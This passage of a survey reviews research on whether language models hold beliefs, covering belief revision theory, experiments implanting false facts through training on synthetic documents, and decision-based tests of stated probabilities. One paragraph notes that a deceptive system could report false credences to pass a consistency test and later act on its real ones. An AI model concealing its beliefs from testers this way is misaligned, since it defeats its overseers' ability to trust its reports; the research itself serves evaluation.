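| Success | K * p includes p |
| Inclusion | K * p includes nothing beyond K + p |
| Vacuity | If p is consistent with K, then K * p is the same as K + p |
| Consistency | K * p is consistent, unless p contradicts itself |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision |

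Suppose a system believes that the forecast predicted rain today and that such forecasts are always right, so it expects rain. It then learns that the day stayed dry. It has to give up one of those two beliefs, and the postulates of AGM theory don't determine which. The theory therefore adds an ordering called entrenchment, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the system is to give them up. If the forecast is still in the system's context, its belief about what the forecast said should be well entrenched, and it should conclude that forecasts are sometimes wrong.

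It isn't always obvious which belief a system should give up. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites the advice to give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and information. A general rule about forecasts explains more than a record of one forecast, so following this advice could mean keeping the rule and concluding that the system had misread the forecast.

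A tester can still check the result without knowing the right ranking. A system that accepts that the day was dry but still affirms both old beliefs fails the consistency postulate. But the theory assumes a logically omniscient agent, and a model that reacts to wording will often fail closure and extensionality for that reason alone. The success postulate is also too strict for a chatbot, since a user may say something false. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes information that should change a model's beliefs from information that should not.

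### Implanting a belief by training

Developers can also change what a model believes by altering its weights. Hofweber and colleagues don't regard this as rational belief revision, because the model isn't responding to a reason, but the coherence norms they defend still apply to the resulting beliefs.

Model editing, which changes a single fact in a model's weights, raises the question of what else the model should change. If a model is edited to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, should it also change its belief about the length of the year, or should it come to believe in something that keeps the year the same length? Hase and colleagues tested editing on a model trained from scratch on text whose coherence they controlled. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's updates fell far short of those of an ideal Bayesian agent.

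Editing also lets testers choose the content of the belief they test, which they normally can't do. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three methods of implanting 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a persuasive system prompt. The second, AlphaEdit, directly altered the weights associated with the fact. The third trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents written as if the fact were true, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

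One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model could learn to repeat this without using it anywhere else, so Slocum and colleagues set three kinds of indirect test:

- In a practical task, the model wrote code for a smart oven or made a web page with a recipe.
- A question about consequences asked about temperature safety in commercial bakeries, without mentioning the false fact.
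- A rough estimate, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, depended on how hot the ovens run and so how long they last.

Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompted models and models trained on artificial documents passed these tests for most facts, while directly edited models did poorly. When challenged, prompted models often abandoned the false belief, but models trained on the documents mostly kept it. The challenges included telling the model that its training had contained something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and having another model argue against the belief over four turns. A prompted model can therefore act on a claim throughout a task without holding it firmly, and a tester who looked only at the oven code would miss this difference between prompted and trained models.

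*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) found that models could answer a question the same way every time and still change the answer after mildly distracting context, so repeating a question doesn't measure how firmly a model holds its answer. Consistent answers to related questions were a better sign that the original answer wouldn't change.

The least plausible facts were the hardest to implant, roughly as entrenchment would predict. A model trained on documents about the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An access table can record this result in separate rows for solving problems and criticising text. A tester who checked only one of these tasks would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

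More reasoning rarely led Qwen3 32B to reject its implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens about six of the facts, with instructions to look for contradictions. In one case it mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. Reasoning did help Filbry and colleagues' models combine evidence already in the prompt, but that is a different task from questioning something learned in training.

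Slocum and colleagues also used probes to examine the networks' internal states. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classed most of the false facts as true, whether prompts or documents had implanted them. The prompted models often abandoned those facts under pressure, so passing this test doesn't establish a firm belief. The researchers then trained stricter probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using implanted false facts, implanted true facts and facts the model already knew. These probes picked out most of the false ones. When documents had implanted the facts, the probes missed all the invented events set after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five set before. But a probe may identify an implanted fact without detecting disbelief. The artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probes may have detected a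 trace of that.

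## Testing whether stated probabilities account for decisions

Tests of coherence and Bayes' rule compare a system's probabilities with one another. A tester also has to record the system's decisions to find out whether the probabilities account for them. Pal and colleagues gave models a goal and calculated what each stated probability implied the models should do. Yamin and colleagues developed a test that doesn't require knowing the goal.

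### Bets, diagnoses and disputed answers

In Pal and colleagues' market test, the best stake depends on the goal. To make the most money on average, a model should put its whole $100 on the side its report favours. To maximise the logarithm of its money when its probability p is above the market price m, it should stake only this fraction of its capital on yes:

(p − m) / (1 − m)

With a probability of 0.554 and a price of 0.454, the fraction is 0.1/0.546, so the best stake is $18.30.

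When the goal was to maximize the logarithm of money, most models' stakes were further from the best bet, on average, than if they had never bet or had treated every event as 50% likely. This could partly reflect trouble with sizing bets, since GPT-4o mini misjudged its stake by $8 and $21 even on a fair coin. The coin-toss prompt also contained a mistake. For a model that assigns a probability of 0.15 to an event priced at 0.25, it listed a stake of $13.30 on no, but the correct stake is $40. The direction of a bet is therefore better evidence than its size, but even the direction matched the model's stated probability at most 79% of the time.

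The wording of the prompt could explain some of the bets in the wrong direction. It described the market as inefficient and told the model to form its own estimate before betting. A model might have formed a new estimate that differed from its earlier report, and bet correctly on the new one. The sample prompt also included an example of a bet on yes but not of a bet on no, which may have tilted the models towards yes. This would make a model's bets agree with each other under both goals, as they mostly did, without making them agree with its reports.

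A second experiment used 767 patient records to test whether models update their credences as Bayes' rule requires. Pal and colleagues gave each model some of a patient's measurements, such as age and glucose level, and read its credence that the patient had diabetes from the probabilities it assigned to T and F. They then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They obtained the model's likelihoods and used the rule to calculate what the second answer should have been. The typical gap between the actual and calculated answers (the square root of the average squared difference) was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent of the seven models, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

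For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, although the model had more information by then. It also did worse than the answer calculated by Bayes' rule, whereas Chen and colleagues had found that departures from the rule often helped. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning, which had helped so much in Filbry and colleagues' tests.

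The third experiment tested whether a model keeps its answer when a user disputes it, for example by saying "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". A consistent model should keep the answers it is confident of more often than the others. Pal and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers the model kept. A correlation of 1 means the share always rises with confidence, and −1 means it always falls.

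Averaged over four sets of questions on code, facts, science and mathematics, the scores based on token probabilities ranged from 0.04 for Llama to 0.88 for GPT-4o mini. The scores depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the same Llama behaviour looked almost perfectly backwards when they used token probabilities (−0.89) but fairly sensible when they sampled many answers (0.64).

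Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44, but it kept 61% of its right answers and 27% of its wrong ones, the largest difference of any model. Its measured confidence may have missed some information about which answers were right that its behaviour reflected.

Pal and colleagues also tried to strengthen the link between confidence and behaviour. Telling Llama to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about others raised its average score from 0.59 to 0.75 with sampled confidence, but only from 0.04 to 0.14 with token probabilities. They then tried activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity as it runs. The pattern was the average activity when the model kept its answer minus the average when it changed its answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, steering raised Mistral's score from −0.47 to 0.46 and Llama's from 0.22 to 0.56. These scores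 may be somewhat too high because they cover the full set, including the 30% of examples used to choose the pattern.

The test with disputed answers assumes less about a model's goals than the betting test does. A model whose goal is to please users may often change its answers when users dispute them, and the test doesn't penalise that. But the model should still be most likely to change the answers it is least sure of.

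### A nearly rational agent with unknown goals

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) generalise this approach in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, an earlier version of *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They ask whether any set of goals could make a system's decisions consistent with its reports. Savage's theorem derives a credence from an agent's choices, whereas this test starts with the stated credence and checks whether the system could have been acting on it.

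The answer depends on how rational the agent has to be. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, acknowledges that people never fully meet the standards of rationality either, but thinks some standard is needed to say how beliefs and actions should be related. The later version of the paper uses a fairly lenient one, the perturbed utility maximiser, which usually prefers better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. If b is its belief, the expected utility of action a is:

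v_a(b) = Σ_θ b(θ) × u(a, θ)

Here θ is the outcome, such as "ill" or "well", b(θ) is the agent's credence in that outcome, and u(a, θ) is the utility of taking action a when the outcome is θ. The agent then chooses a probability λ_a for each action. Its choice, q(b), is the set of probabilities that maximises:

Σ_a λ_a v_a(b) − C(λ)

Without C, the agent would always take the best action. C is a penalty that depends only on the agent's probabilities of choosing each action, and it typically discourages ruling any action out completely. The agent therefore makes mistakes, more often when two actions are nearly equally good.

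Suppose that testing a patient is worth one unit more than not testing if the patient is ill, and one unit less if the patient is well. If the agent's credence that the patient is ill is 0.30, testing is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 relative to not testing. With one common choice of C, Σ λ_a ln λ_a, the agent then tests with probability 1/(1 + e^0.4), or about 40%. At a credence of 0.60, it tests with probability of about 55%.

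The tester doesn't need to know u or C. But the method assumes that utility depends only on the action and the outcome, and that the mistakes are related to the patient only through the agent's belief.

### What the decisions reveal about the outcome

If these assumptions hold, an agent with the same belief about two patients is equally likely to test either of them. Among patients with the same credence, it should therefore test the ill and the well at the same rate:

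P(action | belief, outcome) = P(action | belief)

This condition, called sufficiency, means that the belief contains everything about the outcome that the decisions reveal. It holds because the belief fixes the agent's choice probabilities, and any remaining randomness in the choice is unrelated to the outcome, so learning the outcome can't improve a prediction of the action from the belief.

Suppose a system gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, and then decides which of them to test:

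| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not tested | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The reported probability of 0.30 is accurate on average, because 30 of the 100 patients are ill, so a calibration test would find nothing wrong. But half of the patients the system tested are ill, and only a sixth of those it didn't test. If 0.30 were its full belief about every patient, it should have tested about 40% of the ill (12 patients) and 40% of the well (28 patients). It actually tested 67% of the ill and 29% of the well. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

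The system never saw who was ill, so the extra information must have come from the evidence it was given. For example, many of the 40 patients it tested might have had chest pain, which affected its decision but not its stated probability. An observer who knows that the system tested a patient should raise the estimated probability that the patient is ill from 30% to 50%.

Yamin and colleagues prove that when sufficiency fails, no agent of the kind they define could hold the stated credences and make these decisions, whatever its utilities. Aversion to risk or loss can't explain such a failure. A strong enough aversion to losses could explain why a system with a credence of 0.7 refused the rain bet. But in this example, the aversion would apply equally to all 100 patients, so it couldn't explain why the system tested the ill ones more often.

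However, goals that vary from patient to patient could also explain it. A system that thinks early diagnosis matters more for older patients would test more of them, and older patients are also more likely to be ill. Its decisions would then carry information about illness even if it had no unreported belief. The method allows for unknown goals, but they have to be the same for every patient.

### Whether decisions shift in the right direction

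A system's decisions can satisfy sufficiency without making sense. It could treat ill and well patients alike at each credence, as sufficiency requires, yet test patients less often the more likely it thought they were to be ill. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a condition called monotonicity, which rules this out.

With two outcomes, let p be the credence that the patient is ill, and let d_a be the utility of action a if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is well. Testing normally has a higher d than not testing, because illness is what makes a test worthwhile. Monotonicity requires the average of these differences, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, never to fall as p rises:

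m(p) = Σ_a q_a(p) × d_a

With only two actions, this means that the agent should test at least as often when it reports a higher chance of illness.

The proof compares the agent's choices at a lower credence p and a higher credence p′. At p, the agent does at least as well with its own choice probabilities, q, as it would with q′, its choice probabilities at p′. At p′, it does at least as well with q′ as with q. Adding these two inequalities cancels the cost C and leaves:

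(p′ − p) × (m(p′) − m(p)) ≥ 0

Since p′ is greater than p, m(p′) can't be smaller than m(p).

When there are three or more actions, the tester may not know which actions have a higher d. A doctor who can diagnose, rule out or defer might defer most often at middling credences, and this needn't be a fault. Yamin and colleagues use a linear program to look for values of d, scaled to run from 0 to 1, that make m rise or stay level as credence increases. If no such values exist, the system fails the test. With more than two outcomes, the condition becomes cyclic monotonicity, which means the system could not raise its total expected utility by swapping its patterns of choice between beliefs.

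### What the two conditions establish together

The main theorem of the later version is that a system meets both conditions if and only if there is an agent that really holds the stated beliefs, has some set of utilities, and produces exactly the same combinations of report, outcome and action. The theorem relaxes a technical requirement on C.

The proof constructs the agent using a theorem by Tyrrell Rockafellar, which implies that any pattern of choices that meets the monotonicity condition can be derived from a convex (bowl-shaped) function. That function yields a suitable cost C. The constructed agent then takes each action as often as the real system does at each stated credence. Because of sufficiency, nothing else about the outcome needs to be matched.

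Therefore, no further test that uses only the reports, actions and outcomes from one decision problem can rule out the stated beliefs. To learn more, a tester has to vary the problem, use what is known about the system's goals or look inside the network.

A system can pass without having any meaningful beliefs. For example, a system might report a random number for each patient and toss a coin to decide whether to test. Its actions carry no information about who is ill, so it meets the sufficiency condition. It also meets the monotonicity condition, because it tests half the patients at every reported credence, so the rate never falls as the credence rises. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since an agent indifferent between testing and not testing could behave the same way. It is sensible to check the accuracy of the reports as well, which would show that they are random.

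### Four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested four models from 2025: GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek R1. The tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart and diabetes cases came from real data, and the fever and colic cases came from probability models built by an expert in children's medicine. Each task had 200 cases, and each model saw every case five times.

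In one context, the model read a description of the patient and gave the probability of the condition. In another, it read the same description, reported whether it could make a decision, and then gave the answer it would choose if it had to. The researchers combined the last two replies into a single action: yes, no or defer. The prompts gave no information about how serious different mistakes would be.

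They measured failures of sufficiency in two ways. The first was conditional mutual information, which is how much the action reveals about the outcome once the stated probability is known. It should be zero. For the second, they trained a program to predict the action from the stated probability and measured how much its error fell when it was also given the outcome. For the 100 patients in the example, the mutual information is about 0.06, using natural logarithms, and an ideal predictor's error would fall by about 9%. The table gives the reduction in prediction error for each model and task, with the mutual information in brackets.

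| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4% (0.15) | 14.8% (0.22) | 12.7% (0.14) | 2.8% (0.02) |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% (0.08) | 11.5% (0.19) | 4.7% (0.09) | 0.2% (0.05) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0% (0.07) | 0.6% (0.42) | 8.4% (0.33) | 12.3% (0.27) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% (0.07) | 0.9% (0.17) | 22.8% (0.21) | −2.4% (0.04) |

The mutual information was reliably above zero in all 16 combinations of model and task, so sufficiency failed in every one. The size of the failure is less clear, because prediction improved reliably in only 12 combinations, and often by little. More reasoning seems to have brought GPT-5 closer to sufficiency, since its average improvement in prediction fell from about 12% to 5%.

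The two measures give very different results for Llama on colic, where the mutual information is the highest in the table but the outcome barely improved prediction. If the action revealed that much, an ideal predictor's error should have fallen by more than a quarter. The program may have missed a complicated pattern, or the mutual information estimate may be too high, since each patient appears five times with the same outcome and a chance link for one patient could count as five pieces of evidence. The results are good evidence that some reports leave something out, but the mutual information figures probably shouldn't be used to rank the models.

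Yamin and colleagues also considered whether goals that vary with the patient could explain the failures. They gave the prediction program the full description of the patient as well, and the outcome still reliably improved its predictions in 12 of the 16 combinations. They conclude that context can't explain all of the inconsistency, which seems too strong. The models saw the description but never the outcome, so a program that used the description perfectly would gain nothing from the outcome, whatever system it was predicting. The remaining improvement suggests that the program hadn't fully learned how the decisions depended on the description.

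Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures either. When the researchers rescaled the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies, the mutual information rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. Rescaling can have this effect because the method can merge different stated probabilities into one, which discards information that might have accounted for the decisions.

The models did better on monotonicity. The earlier version of the paper tested it on two actions at a time. It grouped cases by stated probability and looked for pairs of groups in which the choice moved significantly in the wrong direction. Choices between yes and no had no significant violations in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The exception was Llama on diabetes, where half of the comparisons went the wrong way. Violations were more common in comparisons that involved deferring, occurring in up to a third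 of the pairs. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations on any task. Its decisions therefore shifted in the right direction as its stated probabilities changed, even though those probabilities left out some of what the decisions revealed.

### Stable and coherent reports

A belief about a patient should also stay the same when the task changes. Yamin and colleagues told the models in some prompts that they would be scored by squared error, and in others by absolute error. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's stated probabilities changed about as little as they did when the same prompt was repeated. Llama's typically changed by about 0.22, more than twice as much as when the same prompt was repeated. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning changed every model's answers more than the scoring rules did.

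The result for absolute error is harder to interpret than the researchers suggest. A forecaster with a credence of 0.3 expects an absolute error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 if it reports 0.3, but only 0.3 if it reports 0. A system that minimises its expected error would therefore report 0 while its credence stayed at 0.3. The stable answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek may show that their reports don't respond to this incentive.

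The researchers also tested whether the models' probabilities were coherent. Like Potash, they checked the law of total probability using another fact about each patient. The models usually broke the law by much more than a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities did. No model was consistently the most coherent, and models that did better on the decision tests were not necessarily more coherent.

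Pal and colleagues found a similar split in other models. Models that followed Bayes' rule more closely were also better calibrated on the diabetes task (a correlation of 0.96), but calibration was a poor guide to whether a model's bets matched its reports.

### How much a pass or a failure proves

A failed test shows that at least one of the stated credences or assumptions about the agent is wrong, but not which. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the standard axioms of expected utility in language models, though fewer when the models reasoned for longer. A system that chooses erratically might fail the test even if its reports are honest and complete. The actions in the diagnostic tests were also only written answers about whether a patient was likely to have a condition, so they were rather like a second report.

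A pass means only that the test has failed to refute the report. A system can pass even if its stated probabilities are on the wrong scale. For example, a system might always state half of its real credence and test a patient whenever the real credence exceeds 0.4. An observer would see it test whenever it states more than 0.2. The halved numbers contain the same information as the real credences and put the patients in the same order, so they meet both conditions. However, they imply a different goal, because a threshold of 0.4 implies that missing an ill patient is 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary test, while a threshold of 0.2 implies that it is four times as bad. A tester who knew the system's real goal could therefore tell the halved numbers from the real credences, which is the advantage of setting the goal in the prompt, as Pal and colleagues did.

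A capable deceiver could also pass the test. Suppose a system believes a patient is 60% likely to be ill but reports 10%. If it decides as though the chance were 10%, and acts on its reported probability for every other patient too, a tester can't detect from its decisions what it has left out. This deception prevents the system from using its real credence while it is being tested. If it later acts on that credence, a tester who records those decisions as well could find that they contain more information about who is ill than the reports did.

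## Predicting new decisions from an inferred belief

Yamin and colleagues tested whether one stated probability could be the belief behind a system's decisions. Smolin and Wilder instead treat both stated probabilities and decisions as imperfect measurements of a belief. They infer the belief from some of a language model's answers about a case and use it to predict the rest. If the predictions are good, Smolin and Wilder think it is useful to describe the model as having a belief about that case. This is roughly the interpretationist standard.

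### One hidden number

Smolin and Wilder represent the belief about each case as a hidden number z between 0 and 1, such as the degree of belief that a patient is ill. Their basic equations are:

z ~ P

a_j | z ~ F_j(z), independently for each output j

The first line means that z varies from case to case according to some distribution P. The second means that the model's answer to question j, a_j, depends only on z and chance. So if a model tends to bet on illness in the same patients it would screen, that connection must come from z.

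With no limits on F_j, these equations would be compatible with any behaviour. Sixteen yes-or-no answers can be written as sixteen binary digits, and z could be the number with those digits after the point. It would then reproduce every answer, even if the system had tossed coins, without being anything like a degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder therefore allow only a simple link between z and a decision:

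ln [q_j / (1 − q_j)] = α_j + β_j × ln [z / (1 − z)], with β_j > 0

Here q_j is the probability that the model answers yes to question j, and α_j and β_j are constants estimated from the data. Because β_j is positive, a higher z makes yes more likely, as monotonicity requires. The decision threshold is the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely. With β_j = 2 and α_j = ln 4, for example, the model answers yes 20% of the time when z is 0.2, 50% when z is one third and 80% when z is 0.5. A larger β_j would make the switch from no to yes sharper.

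For a stated probability, the equation is:

a_j ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

This is a distribution of numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of z, and a higher φ means the reports cluster more tightly around z. The equation also fixes the scale, since z must equal the probability the model would state on average. Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second hidden number and allowing more flexible curves, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

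### Sixteen questions about each case

The researchers used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of the game Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and forecast which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

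Nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 16 separate prompts about each case. Every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve formed four sets of three, and each set expressed the same decision rule in three ways. In one set, the model should say yes if its credence p is at least one third:

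| Framing | Instruction | When to say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | p ≥ 1/3 |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point otherwise | 2p − (1 − p) ≥ 0, so p ≥ 1/3 |
| Error costs | Missing the disease is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient | 2p ≥ 1 − p, so p ≥ 1/3 |

A bet at r to 1 matches a threshold of 1/(r + 1), provided the model is risk-neutral. In the other sets, r was 4, 9 and 19, giving thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

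Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from about 64% of the cases, used 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and tested the predictions on the rest. For each test case, they used Bayes' rule to infer z from the three probability answers and then predicted the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the probability answers from the decisions.

### How well one number predicts the answers

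The main measure was the concordance index, which is the fraction of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Scores for weaker models were much lower, broadly in line with their general capability. Weaker models answered yes more often as z rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy, while the strongest models switched from no to yes near a definite threshold.

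The researchers kept a case only if they could read all 16 of the model's answers. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but almost none for the strongest models, so the comparison with Llama is less reliable.

These predictions used constants fitted separately to each question, so the observer had already seen how the model answered that question in other cases. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used the same α and β for all the framings and put the instructed threshold, τ, into the equation:

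ln [q / (1 − q)] = α + β × (ln [z / (1 − z)] − ln [τ / (1 − τ)])

They could then fit the equation to thresholds and bets and predict decisions about error costs, or fit it to two domains and predict the third. For the most capable models, the ranking was almost perfect and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation, even when both the framing and the domain were new. An observer could therefore use what such a model had done with patients and experiments to predict its votes in Werewolf without having seen it vote. For weaker models, predictions became much less accurate in new settings. Predictions for Werewolf from the other domains were also less accurate when z came only from the probability answers.

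For the best models, a single stated probability was nearly as useful for predicting decisions as all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder compared how far the concordance index was above 0.5 in each case. For instance, if the index were 0.87 for the stated probability alone and 0.90 for all the other answers, the ratio would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The actual ratio was over 90% for the best models and considerably lower for weak ones.

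Decisions by capable models also revealed little about the true outcome beyond what z contained. This looks better than the failures of sufficiency that Yamin and colleagues found, but the test was easier. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, so z already contained some of the information in that decision.

### Framing effects

Since z is on the same scale as the stated probabilities, a model's fitted threshold can be compared with the one in its instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three framings. The thresholds of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B depended on the framing. Models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction.

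Suppose a model's threshold is 0.33 when the instruction states a probability, but 0.65 when it describes a bet at 2 to 1. With a z of 0.6, the model would screen the patient and refuse the bet. An observer who knew both thresholds could predict both decisions from the same z, even though they look contradictory. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. They also note that risk aversion could explain the higher threshold for bets.

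Capable models can still show framing effects. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same odds as either a chance of success or a chance of failure, such as a "60% chance of a favorable outcome" or a 40% chance of not achieving it. The wording changed the advice in 32.4% of comparisons overall, including 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 0.63% of comparisons switched between yes and no, and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". In a smaller test, converting the probabilities to a standard form reduced changes from 34.2% to 6.7%.

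The prompt gave the models in this study the probability, so the wording seems to have affected how they used it rather than how they estimated it. But the models also had to decide for themselves how likely success needed to be, and they could answer "uncertain". Smolin and Wilder's prompts usually stated a rule and always required a choice, which left less room for the wording to matter.

Older models can show much larger effects. Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that models including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording described losses instead of gains. The difference was smaller in every model when the model could first read two cards with more information about the options. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically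 equivalent versions of a voting problem and found that the share of answers choosing one option rose from 4.3% in one version to 68.8% in the other. But the best vote may depend on how others vote, so a model could reasonably respond to the wording if it expected other voters to do so.

### Whether the belief belongs to the model or the instance

Each of the 16 prompts started a new instance, which wrote its own reasoning before answering. The predictions therefore worked across instances, and z described what those instances had in common. Smolin and Wilder ran a branching experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to find out how much instances differ, using 30 cases from each domain. Each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about a case. The researchers then asked for a probability at the end of each piece and sampled five separate answers, which gave 25 answers per case.

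The intraclass correlation was typically about 0.5, so differences between the five pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in answers to the same case. For example, if a model's probabilities for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average answers for the different pieces of reasoning would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and so would the answers that followed the same piece of reasoning (7² + 7² is about 10²). Two instances that share their reasoning would therefore tend to agree more closely than two that share only the patient's profile, but they would still differ.

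In a second experiment, the researchers collected all 16 answers from each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. They could usually predict some of an instance's answers from those of an instance that had reasoned differently, but predictions from answers that followed the same reasoning were generally better, sometimes much better. It is therefore reasonable to attribute a broad belief about a patient to the model, and a more specific one to an instance that has reasoned about that patient.

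The first prompt in each branch asked how likely the event was but didn't request a number. A model could still have written one, or a phrase such as "quite unlikely", and some of the correlation may come from later answers repeating that conclusion. Researchers could test this by removing the conclusion from the reasoning and measuring how much of the correlation remains.

### Why other studies found less agreement

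Differences in capability explain part of the conflict with less favourable studies. Most of the models that Pal and colleagues tested were older or smaller than Smolin and Wilder's strongest. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), another account of Pal and colleagues' experiments, found that models that were better at a task also tended to act more consistently with their reports (average correlation 0.51). Another group also found some favourable evidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, although those estimates were too high.

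Capability can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3.2 was tested both in Smolin and Wilder's study and in another with much less favourable results. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining scored 0, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), or about 91% when the penalty is 10. Models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, DeepSeek's average stated confidence was 85%. At penalties of 10 or more, only 18% of its choices followed the rule.

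Wang and colleagues compared each decision with the threshold in the instructions, while Smolin and Wilder, in their main test, fitted a threshold to the model's behaviour and checked how well z ranked the cases. A model that answers 98 of 100 questions and abstains on the two it is least sure of has a perfect concordance index, whatever the penalty. Its stated confidence ranks the questions correctly, but the threshold it acts on is far too low. When Wang and colleagues corrected this by having an outside program apply the right threshold to the stated confidence, DeepSeek's average loss, adjusted for the size of the penalty, fell from 0.795 to 0.115.

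Small models can fail to apply a threshold even when they are told the probability. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave models with 3 to 8 billion weights a possible answer, the probability that it was correct, and a rule for when to abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.04. On ordinary questions, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% made almost no difference.

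A belief can also change when the prompt mentions what is at stake. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for a probability, then gave them the same evidence with penalties for each kind of mistake and asked for both a probability and a decision. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, the stated probability moved by about 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random sampling would explain, and between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. With step-by-step reasoning, the share of contradictory decisions was only 5 to 8% for three of the larger models. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning in every prompt, which may have made their results more favourable.

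Pal and colleagues also let models use a search tool when they were unsure of an answer. Models generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and it was close to zero for some combinations of model and confidence measure. The researchers find it plausible that none of their methods measured the belief the model acted on. Smolin and Wilder's approach allows for this possibility because it doesn't treat any single answer as the belief.

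A difference in scale explains the betting results less convincingly. It would make a model bet against its stated probability only if the market price lay between that probability and the one it acted on. The GPT models often bet against their reports more than half the time, so this would have to happen on most questions. Their credences may instead have changed when they were shown the market, or they may have had no stable credences.

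### Prediction and belief

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that language models have beliefs. A thermostat, for example, is also predictable. Wilder agrees that predictability isn't enough without some standard of rationality. Smolin and Wilder reply that their test requires more than an ordinary prediction program would. The hidden number has to affect every decision in a simple way that fits decision theory, and work in framings and domains not used in the fitting. They argue that if a model passes, evaluations that rely on its beliefs, such as tests for lying, are more likely to succeed.

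The hidden number could still measure something other than belief in the event. All 16 questions about a patient include the same profile, so a general impression that the patient sounds unwell might be what links the answers. This explanation is less plausible for the strongest models, which respond appropriately to thresholds from 5% to 33.3%. Researchers could test it with patients who sound ill but are unlikely to have kidney disease.

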